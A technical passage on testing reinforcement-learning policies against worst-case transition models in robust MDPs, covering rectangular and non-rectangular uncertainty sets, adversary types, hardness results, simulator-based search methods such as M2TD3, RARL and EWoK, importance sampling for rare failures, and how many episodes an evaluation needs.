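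The process converges because each sweep is a contraction. If two sets of values differ by at most $d$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one sweep. This holds because the discounted next values differ by at most $\gamma d$ under any single model, so their minimums over the models also differ by at most $\gamma d$. The largest error after $t$ sweeps is therefore at most $\gamma^t$ times the largest initial error.

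Take the fast policy from the machine example, and let the adversary choose any breaking probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and any repair probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Both values start at zero, so the first sweep gives 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. A working machine is now worth more, so the adversary chooses the highest breaking probability and the lowest repair probability. The second sweep gives

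$$v(\text{working}) = 1 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0) = 1.63$$

$$v(\text{broken}) = 0.9\,(0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0) = 0.27$$

The third gives 2.10 and 0.61, and the values eventually settle at 5.78 and 4.22. After 61 sweeps the error is certain to be below 0.01. (Any tolerance leaves some error, which can matter when two policies are close.)

Policy iteration usually needs fewer rounds. It starts with one model from the set, solves the ordinary Bellman equations exactly, and then lets the adversary choose the worst transitions given those values. If the first model has breaking probability 0.1 and repair probability 0.7, the return is 8.90. The adversary then changes both probabilities to 0.3, which lowers the return to 5.78, and no further change lowers it.

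Both methods also produce a worst model, which the tester can inspect or load into a simulator. If the set is rectangular, the same model is worst for every starting state, but otherwise the worst model can depend on where the episode starts.

### Finding the worst next-state probabilities

Step 2 contains a small optimization problem. For a given state and action, let $x(s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')$ be the reward plus the discounted value of reaching next state $s'$. The adversary chooses the allowed probabilities that minimize the average of $x$.

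For a total variation ball, the adversary moves probability from the best next states to the worst one until it uses up the radius. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 2, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal average is 7.2. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 from the first state to the third, and the average falls by $0.1 \times 8$ to 6.4. If the radius were larger than 0.5, the adversary would move all of the first state's probability and then some of the second's.

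In a plain total variation ball, the adversary can send a robot from any state to the worst state in the table, even if the nominal model gives that transition zero probability and no physical change could cause it. The tester can prevent this by allowing only transitions that have positive probability under the nominal model.

For a KL ball of radius $\rho$, the problem reduces to a search over a single number $\lambda$:

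$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,x(s') = \max_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ -\lambda \log \sum_{s'} P_0(s')\, e^{-x(s')/\lambda} - \lambda\rho \right\}$$

The function on the right is concave in $\lambda$, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum. When the maximum is at a positive $\lambda$, the worst probabilities are proportional to $P_0(s')\,e^{-x(s')/\lambda}$. In the three-state example with $\rho = 0.05$, the best $\lambda$ is about 10.3. The probabilities become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the average falls to 6.19. The KL adversary changes the probabilities of all three states, including the middle one, which the total variation adversary did not change.

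The tester solves this small problem separately for each action if the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the set is s-rectangular, the tester solves one problem per state that covers all the actions, weighting each by how often the policy chooses it.

### What rectangularity can cost

Suppose a factory has two workshops, and the tester doesn't know which one the policy will run in. The first has new machines and slow repairs. Wear is low, so a machine breaks with probability 0.1 under the fast policy and 0.05 under the slow policy, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.3. The second has worn machines and fast repairs. Wear is high, so the breaking probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.7.

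This set isn't rectangular, because it has no model with high wear and slow repairs. The smallest rectangular set that contains both workshops also includes that combination.

| Policy | New machines, slow repairs | Worn machines, fast repairs | Worst of the two | Worst in the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.04 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 5.78 |
| Slow | 7.13 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 6.43 |

The fast policy is better in both workshops, so the tester should prefer it. Robust value iteration would rank the slow policy higher because the worst case it uses is a workshop that doesn't exist.

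*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) points out that value iteration can compute the worst-case return over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the true uncertainty set. This gives a lower bound on the true worst-case return, so a policy that meets a required return on the larger set also meets it on the true set. The bound is less useful for comparing policies, because it may be much looser for one than for another. Here it is 1.52 too low for the fast policy and 0.69 too low for the slow one.

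Non-rectangular sets also arise when the tester estimates transition probabilities from data. Li and colleagues note that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids that link the errors in different states. A rectangular set around such a region adds corners where every estimate is badly wrong at once. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for a Euclidean ball, the ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. How far the worst-case return drops depends on whether the extra corners contain models that hurt the policy, not only on their volume.

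### Static and dynamic adversaries

In the factory, a static adversary has to pick one workshop, while a dynamic one can switch at every step. If the dynamic adversary can see whether the machine is working, it picks the workshop with the worn machine while the machine runs and the one with slow repairs once it breaks. The return is then 5.78, the same as in the rectangular set.

This holds in general for policies that depend only on the current state. A dynamic adversary that sees the current state before choosing can reach exactly the worst case of the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. If it also sees the policy's action, it can reach the worst case of the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the original set.

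If the set is already s-rectangular, a dynamic adversary that sees only the state has no advantage over one that fixes a single transition model. It faces an ordinary decision process, where the best choice in a state doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events, so it can make the same choice on every visit. These fixed choices, one for each state, form a single transition model. This reasoning fails for a policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, because the adversary's best choice may then depend on the contents of that memory.

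A third kind of dynamic adversary knows the previous state and action but must choose the next model before it sees the current state. In an s-rectangular set this restriction makes no difference, because the adversary can prepare a choice for every possible state in advance. In other sets it matters, and Grand-Clément shows that the adversary then faces a partially observable problem, in which it tracks the probability of being in each state. For the fast policy and the two workshops, this adversary can lower the return to 6.85, compared with the static value of 7.30 and the 5.78 that an adversary can reach if it sees the machine.

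The gap between static and dynamic adversaries can be much larger. In the two-room example, a static adversary that may use any mixture of the two models can lower the robot's return to 4.99. A dynamic adversary can alternate between the "go right" and "go left" models, so the robot changes rooms at every step and earns nothing.

A tester therefore has to choose the adversary that matches the expected changes. If a robot's mass is unknown but constant throughout an episode, a static adversary is the right one, and a rectangular evaluation may be too pessimistic. If the disturbances can change at every step and depend on the state, the rectangular evaluation is exact.

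### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for non-rectangular sets. Their theorem concerns polyhedral sets, which are defined by a finite number of linear constraints, and the hard problem is deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given number.

Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a road network can visit every town exactly once and return home. Each of the $n$ towns is a state, and a traveler earns 1 for each step spent in the home town. The policy has no choices to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, aiming to keep the traveler away from home as long as possible.

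The set's only constraint linking the states is that, for each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the towns must add up to 1. This limits the average time between visits home to $n$ steps. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this value only if the traveler comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time. The adversary can achieve this only if the network has a full tour, so computing the worst-case return would reveal whether one exists.

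According to Li and colleagues, the 2013 theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst-case return for every such set to accuracy $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the problem size and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. They add that the most one can realistically hope for is a running time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, which would still make moderate accuracy practical.

Another proof in Grand-Clément's notes rules out even a method that is polynomial in both the problem size and $1/\epsilon$ for polyhedral sets in general. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. It constructs a problem whose worst-case return is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other. Finding $k$ is also NP-hard. Group sizes of 20 and 21 give returns that differ by about 0.002, and in a network of $n$ people the differences are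 never smaller than about $1/n^2$. Such a method would therefore find $k$ efficiently. The rewards in this proof depend on the next state, but adding the previous state to the description of the current one turns them into ordinary state rewards.

These results are about the hardest cases as problems grow. They don't rule out efficient evaluation for families of sets with helpful structure, for a particular set of moderate size, or for a set with only a few unknown parameters. If a set depends only on friction and mass, for example, the tester can solve the Bellman equations for each pair of values on a fine grid with little computation.

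### Sets with shared factors

One such family ties states together through a few shared causes. In a factor set, also called r-rectangular, every row of the transition table is a mixture of the same $r$ distributions:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{s,a}(i)\, w_i(s')$$

The weights $u_{s,a}(i)$ are known and fixed. The adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. For example, if one factor describes what happens on dry ground and another describes what happens on wet ground, changing the wet-ground factor affects every state where the ground may be wet.

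If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, evaluation is easy. In every state the adversary wants the same thing, which is to make the average next value under each factor as low as possible, so the states never pull a factor in different directions. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{s,a}(i) \min_{w_i \in \mathcal{W}_i} \sum_{s'} w_i(s')\, v(s')\right]$$

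Each sweep needs only $r$ small minimizations, however many states and actions there are. But Grand-Clément proves that the worst-case return equals that of the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the factor set. For a fixed policy, using a factor set therefore saves computation but doesn't make the evaluation less pessimistic. A factor set also can't express the link between the two workshops, because the adversary would have to choose the wear and the repairs together.

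If the reward does depend on the next state, the worst cases for two states may require changing the same factor in opposite directions. Evaluation is then NP-hard even with a single factor. The social network proof above uses a set of this kind.

### Searching a general set

Li and colleagues propose two methods for sets without such structure. Both describe the models by a vector of parameters $\xi$ and use the gradient of the return, which shows how a small change in each transition probability would affect the policy's return. Changing a state's transition probabilities has a larger effect if the policy often reaches that state, and if the returns from the possible next states differ widely.

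The first method moves $\xi$ in the direction that lowers the return, but adds random noise at every step:

$$\xi_{m+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\Xi}\left(\xi_m - \eta\,\nabla_{\xi} J(\pi, P^{\xi_m}) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\; z_m\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $z_m$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the projection returns $\xi$ to the allowed set $\Xi$ if a step leaves it. The noise lets the search escape from models that are worse than their neighbors but not the worst overall. A larger $\beta$ reduces the noise and concentrates the search more strongly on the worst models. With suitable settings, the expected return under the final model is within $\epsilon$ of the worst case for any convex $\Xi$. The number of steps that guarantees this accuracy grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as expected from the hardness results.

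The second method is faster but only approximate. It repeatedly finds the model that looks worst according to the current gradient and moves part of the way toward it. It stops within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and its error is at most

$$\delta_d\,(2\epsilon + \delta_{\mathcal{P}})$$

The term $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much further the adversary could lower the return if the set were s-rectangular, so it is zero for sets that already are. The factor $\delta_d$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state under one model and under another. The bound also assumes that every state can be reached from every other under every model in the surrounding rectangular set.

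The guarantee can be very loose. For the fast policy and all mixtures of the two workshops, $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ is 1.53 and $\delta_d$ is 3.84, so the bound allows an error of almost 5.9, although the return over this set only ranges from 7.30 to 8.04. The return falls steadily as the mixture shifts from the first workshop to the second, so the method still finds the correct worst-case return.

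A tester can often get a tighter check by bounding the worst-case return from both sides. The return under any model the search finds is an upper bound, and the worst-case return over the surrounding rectangular set is a lower bound. In this example, the upper bound is 7.30 and the lower bound is 5.78. If one policy's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the tester can rank the two policies without finding either exact value.

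### One budget for the whole table

Kumar and colleagues study sets in which the adversary has a single budget for changing the entire transition table:

$$\mathcal{U}_p = \left\{P : \|P - P_0\|_p \le \beta,\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) = 1\right\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ adds up the changes over all states and actions. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean distance between the tables. A large change in one state leaves less budget for the others, so the set isn't rectangular.

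The fast machine has nominal breaking and repair probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, which give a return of 8.59. With a Euclidean budget just large enough to change one of these probabilities by 0.2, the adversary does best by raising the breaking probability to about 0.28 and lowering the repair probability to about 0.41, which reduces the return to 6.52. The smallest rectangular set containing the Euclidean ball would let the adversary change both probabilities by the full 0.2, giving 5.78 again.

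The method of Kumar and colleagues starts from the fact that once the adversary has decided how much to spend on each state and action, the remaining problem is (s,a)-rectangular. The worst model then has a simple form:

$$P = P_0 - b\,k^{\top}$$

The vector $b$ contains the size of the perturbation to each row of the table, and $k$ is a direction, the same in every row, that moves probability from some next states to others. This form lets us write the loss of return in terms of quantities computed under the nominal model, without solving a new set of Bellman equations for every $b$ and $k$.

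A binary search then finds the largest possible loss. The algorithm tries a loss $\lambda$ and checks whether the adversary can achieve at least that much. If so, it tries a higher value next, and otherwise a lower one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss lies between 0 and 10, so ten checks determine it to within 0.01.

However, each check requires optimizing over all the ways to split the budget. For $p = 2$, this means finding the vector with no negative entries that a certain matrix stretches the most. Problems of this form are NP-hard for general matrices, and Kumar and colleagues solve theirs only approximately, using eigenvectors. Since the approximation can miss the best split, the algorithm may underestimate the loss and therefore overestimate the worst-case return. The method also requires a budget small enough that no probability becomes negative.

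In experiments with $p = 2$, the algorithm found much larger losses than random sampling of models in the same computing time. A general-purpose local optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the 2013 hardness theorem doesn't apply to these sets. Its proof encodes a hard integer problem using many linear constraints, but a single budget gives only one constraint, which makes the integer problem easy. Whether an efficient exact method exists is still an open question, because they show only that this proof fails for these sets, and the step inside each check remains unsolved.

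## How is the worst case searched for when only a simulator is available?

A simulator can run episodes under any model the tester sets, but it usually doesn't provide the table of transition probabilities that exact methods need. The tester can only try models. The return under each one is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from the error of estimating it from a limited number of episodes, so a worse model may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

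A lower bound on the worst-case return has to hold for every model in the set, including untested ones. The tester can run every model on a short list, but for a continuous range the tester needs a limit on how far the return can fall between tested models. Suppose a tester runs the fast machine with breaking probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and measures returns of 8.59, 7.53 and 6.71. Every value in the range is within 0.05 of a tested one. If the tester knows that the return never changes by more than 12.1 per unit of breaking probability, the worst-case return is between about 6.1 and 6.71.

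Testers rarely know such a slope, but they can use a general bound when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If no row of the transition table changes by more than $\delta$ in total variation, the return changes by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here the return could drop by as much as 4.5, so the lower bound falls to 2.2. The bound is useless for a deterministic robot simulator, because even a tiny change in friction can produce a total variation distance of 1.

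The same asymmetry affects comparisons between policies. If the lowest returns a search finds are 5.2 for policy A and 4.8 for policy B, B's worst case is at most 4.8, but A's could be lower than that. Ranking A above B relies on the assumption that the search was about equally thorough for both.

### Searching over the simulator's parameters

A mesh search needs only a range for each parameter, and its result is the lowest mean return at any mesh point. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) introduced M2TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. To evaluate each policy, they ran 30 episodes at each of 10, 100 or 1,000 mesh points, depending on the number of parameters. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the largest mesh takes up to 30 million steps per policy, six times the 5 million used for training.

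Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, rescale mass and friction by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 on an 11-by-11 grid centered on the nominal model. They report the lowest mean reward at each distance from the center, rather than a single minimum for the whole grid. These scores indicate how much change a policy tolerates before it fails. Each score covers only the cells at exactly that distance, so scores can rise farther out. The worst case within a given distance is therefore the lowest score up to and including that distance.

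Black-box optimization chooses each new batch of models using the results of the last one. CMA-ES, a common method, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of parameter vectors from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the policy in each of these models.
3. Shift and reshape the distribution towards the vectors that gave the lowest returns.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Testing fifty batches of 20 models takes as much computation as testing the 1,000-point mesh, and the number of models doesn't have to grow tenfold with each added parameter. The search typically fails by settling on a model that is only locally worst or by being misled by noise.

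Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, compared CMA-ES with a mesh as the search step of a training method called IWOCS. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the final policies averaged 1.88 in the worst case with CMA-ES and 2.04 with the mesh. These scores are indirect evidence about the searches because they measure the trained policies. Both versions did poorly on the Ant robot. Zouitine et al. suggest that almost zero mass and friction make the robot's movement chaotic, which makes the optimization very noisy.

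### Gradient steps through a critic

M2TD3, RARL, EWoK and IWOCS are methods for training robust policies. Each searches for dynamics under which the current policy performs poorly, and a tester can reuse that search by freezing the policy.

M2TD3 relies on a critic, a neural network that predicts discounted return. An ordinary critic takes a state and an action as input, while this one also takes the model's parameters $\omega$. For a frozen policy, the search would go like this:

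1. Run the policy in models from across the range and record the transitions together with $\omega$.
2. Train the critic $Q(s,a,\omega)$ on these records.
3. Start with several parameter vectors, and adjust them by gradient descent to lower the average of $Q(s,\pi(s),\omega)$ over the recorded states.
4. Run new episodes in the resulting models and report the lowest measured return.

Step 4 is essential because the critic's prediction may be above or below the true return, so it can't serve as a bound. The first two steps take most of the computation, and the descent needs no simulation.

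Tanabe and colleagues keep five candidate vectors because a single one can get stuck at a local minimum. They redraw a candidate at random if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst of the five. On a pole-balancing task, training with five candidates gave a worst-case return of 822, compared with 577 for one, though the standard errors were above 110.

Even so, Tanabe and colleagues report that the parameter their method selects can differ from the true worst one, because the descent may be incomplete, the critic may be poorly trained, or the critic's values may not match the actual returns. One source of mismatch is that the average in step 3 covers states recorded under many models. If a heavy robot spends most of its time on the ground but most of the records show robots standing up, the average is a poor measure of how the heavy robot performs.

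The worst model can also change as the policy learns. On HalfCheetah, the friction value that gave the lowest return alternated between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The method selected values near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 later, so it partly followed the changes. But a worst model saved earlier in training may be harmless to the final policy.

### Training an adversary

RARL uses a second learner as the adversary. The adversary observes the state, applies forces to the robot at every step, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. A frozen policy is part of the adversary's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. The tester has to specify where the forces act and how large they can be. An adversary can set masses or friction instead of forces, but if it can change them at every step, the policy is tested against a dynamic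 adversary even when the real parameters would stay constant.

Tanabe and colleagues trained five policies per method for 2 million steps each and tested them this way. They froze each policy, trained three new adversaries against it for 2 million steps each, measured the policy's return every 100,000 steps, and took the lowest of the 60 results. Testing each policy therefore took three times as many training steps as training it. The table lists the mean return without forces first, then the mean of the lowest returns.

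| Task | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,300 / 10,200 | 12,100 / 11,200 | 11,500 / 10,700 |
| Hopper | 3,480 / 500 | 3,550 / 1,790 | 3,250 / 2,640 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 / 30 | 1,000 / 230 | 1,000 / 830 |
| Walker | 4,180 / 3,740 | 4,270 / 3,610 | 4,590 / 4,260 |

All three methods balance the pendulum perfectly without forces, but the adversaries make the TD3 policies fail almost completely. On Hopper, the gap between M2TD3 and domain randomization is smaller than the latter's standard error of 1,250. On HalfCheetah, all three methods lose about a tenth of their return or less, which could mean that the policies are robust, that the forces are too small to matter, or that the adversaries learned badly.

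When this method fails, it is usually because of poor learning, which makes the policy look better than it is. Taking the lowest of 60 noisy measurements tends to make the policy look worse than it is, because some of them will be low by chance.

### Changing the next state

EWoK, introduced by Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, needs no parameters to vary. At each step it simulates $N$ possible next states from the nominal model and picks state $s^i$ with probability proportional to

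$$e^{-v(s^i)/\kappa}$$

Here $v$ is a learned estimate of the policy's value under the harmful dynamics, and a smaller $\kappa$ puts more weight on low-value states. The worst model in a KL ball has the same exponential form. If the values were exact and $\kappa$ were correct for each state and action, repeated updates would converge to the worst-case values, with each update multiplying the error by at most $\gamma$. To test a frozen policy, the tester trains only $v$ and then measures the return under the resampled dynamics.

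Each step requires $N$ simulated transitions, and the simulator must be able to repeat a step from the same state. The transitions must also be random, because in a deterministic simulator all $N$ next states are identical and there is nothing to choose from. Wang and colleagues therefore add noise to the states or actions.

A small $N$ also weakens the adversary. If a robot slips in 1% of transitions, ten draws include a slip only 9.6% of the time, so the adversary can't raise the slip rate above 9.6%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small $N$ gave little gain in robustness, but raising it didn't always help. They also use the same $\kappa$ in every state, so the KL radius differs between states, and the tester doesn't know in advance which uncertainty set the measured return belongs to.

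In a deterministic simulator, the tester can instead shift each next state slightly in the direction that lowers its value. Herremans and colleagues do this with gradient steps, moving the state back whenever it leaves a ball around the original prediction. One to three steps were enough to reach a local optimum. Chen and colleagues take ten such steps in their work on smoother critics, but warn that a critic is usually not convex and its gradients can be badly wrong. The shifted state may also be physically impossible, with a foot below the floor, for example.

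Herremans and colleagues run this search inside a learned model of the dynamics and use it to plan better actions. On a robot-arm task, planning did worse than the original policy unless they cut off predictions on which several learned models disagreed. A tester who searches in a learned model may likewise mistake an error in the model for a weakness in the policy. Only a return measured in the simulator, under dynamics in the uncertainty set, gives an upper bound on the worst-case return.

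### Adding worst models one at a time

IWOCS builds up a list of harmful models. It trains a policy for one model, searches the whole set for the model that hurts this policy most, trains on that model too, and combines the results into a new policy. It repeats this until the search finds no model on which the policy does worse than expected. When the policy is frozen, only the search step remains, so IWOCS needs as much computation as the search method it uses and fails where that method fails.

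The list is also useful in testing. A model in which one policy performs badly also gives an upper bound on the worst-case performance of every other policy, so a tester can pool the worst models found for all the policies and run every policy in each of them. This takes little computation compared with the searches and often reveals weaknesses that a policy's own search missed.

The results on HumanoidStandup are a reason to check the search. In the first round, all ten runs selected the model with parameter values 7.21 and 14.41, although the ranges go up to 8 and 16. The values listed fit a ten-point mesh that stops one step short of each upper limit, so the search apparently left out the heaviest combination. In four runs, the second round selected the same model again and training stopped. For each of these runs, the paper lists two different returns for the same policy in the same model,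 one of about 57,000 and one between 138,000 and 158,000. A tester should run new episodes in any worst model before reporting it.

### Giving every policy an equally strong opponent

RARL and similar methods train an adversary that can be reused for testing, but testing each policy against its own adversary can rank methods differently from testing them all on the same perturbations. Zouitine and colleagues ran both tests in RRLS. When each policy faced its own adversary, NR-MDP had a higher return than RARL on four of the five tasks, for example 5,580 to 2,900 on Ant. But on the common mesh of masses and friction, RARL had the better worst case on all five.

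The two adversaries differ in what they are allowed to do, how much power they have and how well they learned to use it. A policy gets a high score if its adversary is incompetent or has little power. The score also depends on the policy's general quality. RARL had a very low return against its own adversary on HalfCheetah, but it also did worse on average than plain TD3 over the HalfCheetah mesh, where it had no adversary, so a strong adversary may not be the only reason for the low return.

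An adversary left over from training may also be out of date. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the policy picks $x$ to maximize $y^2 - x^2 + \alpha xy$ and the adversary picks $y$ to minimize it. If they take turns giving their best reply, the policy plays $x = \alpha y/2$ and the adversary plays $y = -\alpha x/2$. With $\alpha = 4$ and a start at $y = 1$, the moves are $x = 2$, $y = -4$, $x = -8$ and so on, getting further from the solution, $x = y = 0$. If the policy moves last in training, the adversary's final move is a reply to an earlier policy.

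A fairer test trains a new adversary against each frozen policy, with the same allowed disturbances, learning algorithm, number of steps and number of restarts every time. An adversary trained against policy A may never find the disturbances that make policy B fail. *UACER* (2025), which proposes another adversarial training method, uses this test for its final scores.

An equal budget still doesn't guarantee equally thorough searches, since some weaknesses take longer to find. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) notes that a poorly trained adversary could make a policy's worst-case reward look too high, and tracks the adversary's progress against each fixed policy. If the policy's return is still falling when the budget runs out, the search was too short. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, because the adversary may be stuck. Another check is to run each policy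 against the adversaries trained for the others. If one of them lowers the policy's return more than its own adversary did, the search for that policy was incomplete.

### Searching for rare failures

Most of these searches work best when returns get gradually worse toward the worst model. If a robot walks normally in almost every model and falls only in a tiny region of the model space, nearly all trials give the same result and provide no information about where to search next.

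Random testing takes many episodes to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that being confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes. One of their simulated humanoids trained for 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it at random would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than it was trained on.

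They instead trained a network to predict failures from the starting conditions, using data from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed more often. Their search draws many random starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. In the median case, it found a failure after 5 episodes on a driving task and 33 on the humanoid task, 198 and 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. The driving task varied the shape of the track and the humanoid task varied the starting pose, but the same procedure can search over the parameters of a transition model.

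The method assumes that the final policy fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't sufficient if the failures are completely different.

The failures found in such a search are far more common than they would be under random testing, so their share is not the failure rate. **Importance sampling** corrects for this. If the tester draws conditions $x_i$ from a proposal distribution $q$ instead of the original distribution $p$, the estimated failure rate is

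$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of models are hard, the policy fails in 1% of episodes in those models, and it never fails elsewhere. Random testing sees one failure per 10,000 episodes. Drawing only hard models gives one per 100 episodes, each with a weight of 0.01, and the estimate is still correct on average.

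The estimate is too low if $q$ leaves out models in which the policy can fail. If the policy also fails once in 5,000 episodes in the easy models, the true failure rate is almost three times the estimate, and the data contain no sign of the error. Drawing 10% of the models from the original distribution removes this bias and keeps every weight at 10 or below. But a failure in an easy model would still occur only about once in 50,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes would probably contain none.

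More recent work uses the same estimator and focuses mostly on finding better proposals. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. Random testing would need about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100, which is enough for a standard error of about 10% of the rate. The paper's proposal includes some broader sampling so that every possible failure can be drawn. If the proposal changes every step of an episode, the weights for the steps multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per step becomes almost 14,000 after 100 steps, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

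*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, uses the cross-entropy method. It draws cases from a proposal distribution, shifts the distribution towards those that failed, and repeats. This can concentrate the search on the first kind of failure it finds. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can miss less likely kinds of failure and give a biased estimate. It searches in the input space of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple random noise into realistic cases. For problems with many dimensions, *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds the proposal from several distributions that each vary mainly in a few directions.

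*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only part of the failure space. It proposes an importance sampling estimator of the failure probability with a finite-sample guarantee, meaning the error stays within a stated limit with a stated confidence. Such a guarantee doesn't give a lower bound on the worst-case return, because a policy that fails in one of a million models has a very low failure rate, but that model is still its worst case.

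## How many transition models and evaluation episodes are needed?

Every search in the previous section relied on mean returns from a limited number of episodes. How to divide a fixed budget between models and episodes depends on whether the tester wants the return under one model, the average across models or the worst case. The calculations here cover only frozen policies, so they leave out differences between training seeds.

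### Episodes in a single model

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the discounted return from one episode to the next under a fixed model. The mean of $n$ episodes then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $n$ is large enough for the mean to be roughly normal, being within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with 95% confidence requires

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

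With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is 35 episodes. In practice, the tester has to estimate $\sigma$ from a trial batch.

This approximation can fail badly when a few episodes have very different returns from the rest. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the others. About one in six 35-episode tests would include no returns of 0. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the tester would report a mean return of exactly 10, although the true mean is 9.5.

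Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't use $\sigma$. It only requires that all returns lie within a range of width $R$, and it holds with confidence $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For returns between 0 and 10, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 episodes. The number is so much larger because the inequality must hold even in the most variable case, in which half the episodes return 0 and half return 10. Even the normal approximation would require 385 episodes in that case.

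The range depends on the discount factor. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) applies Hoeffding's inequality to episodes that end after $T$ steps, whose returns have a range of $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Since the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range, keeping the error within 0.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$ takes about 73,800 episodes. Keeping it within 5, which is the same fraction of the range as 0.5 is for $\gamma = 0.9$, still takes 738.

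Published tests often use far fewer. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, runs ten episodes per task, which gives a 95% interval of about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which would narrow the interval to about ±10 points. Chen and colleagues use 20 episodes per condition in RobustRLlib, which gives a mean return accurate to within about 0.44 standard deviations.

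A test over many models needs more episodes per model if all the estimates have to be right at once. With 95% confidence for each of 1,000 models, as many as 50 estimates on average could be off by more than 0.5. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the union bound divides the allowed failure probability by the number of models. This raises Hoeffding's figure from 738 to about 2,120 episodes per model, or 2.12 million in total. If every estimate is within 0.5 of its true value, the lowest estimate is also within 0.5 of the lowest true value. The normal approximation rises from 35 to about 150 episodes per model, but it is less trustworthy at such extreme confidence levels.

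### Averaging over randomly drawn models

Suppose the tester draws $K$ models at random, runs $n$ episodes in each, and averages everything. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true return $J(\pi, P)$ between models. The average has two independent sources of error. The mean of the $K$ true returns differs from the mean over the whole distribution, with variance $\tau^2/K$. The episode noise, averaged over $Kn$ episodes, adds $\sigma^2/(Kn)$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the average episode variance over the models. Therefore

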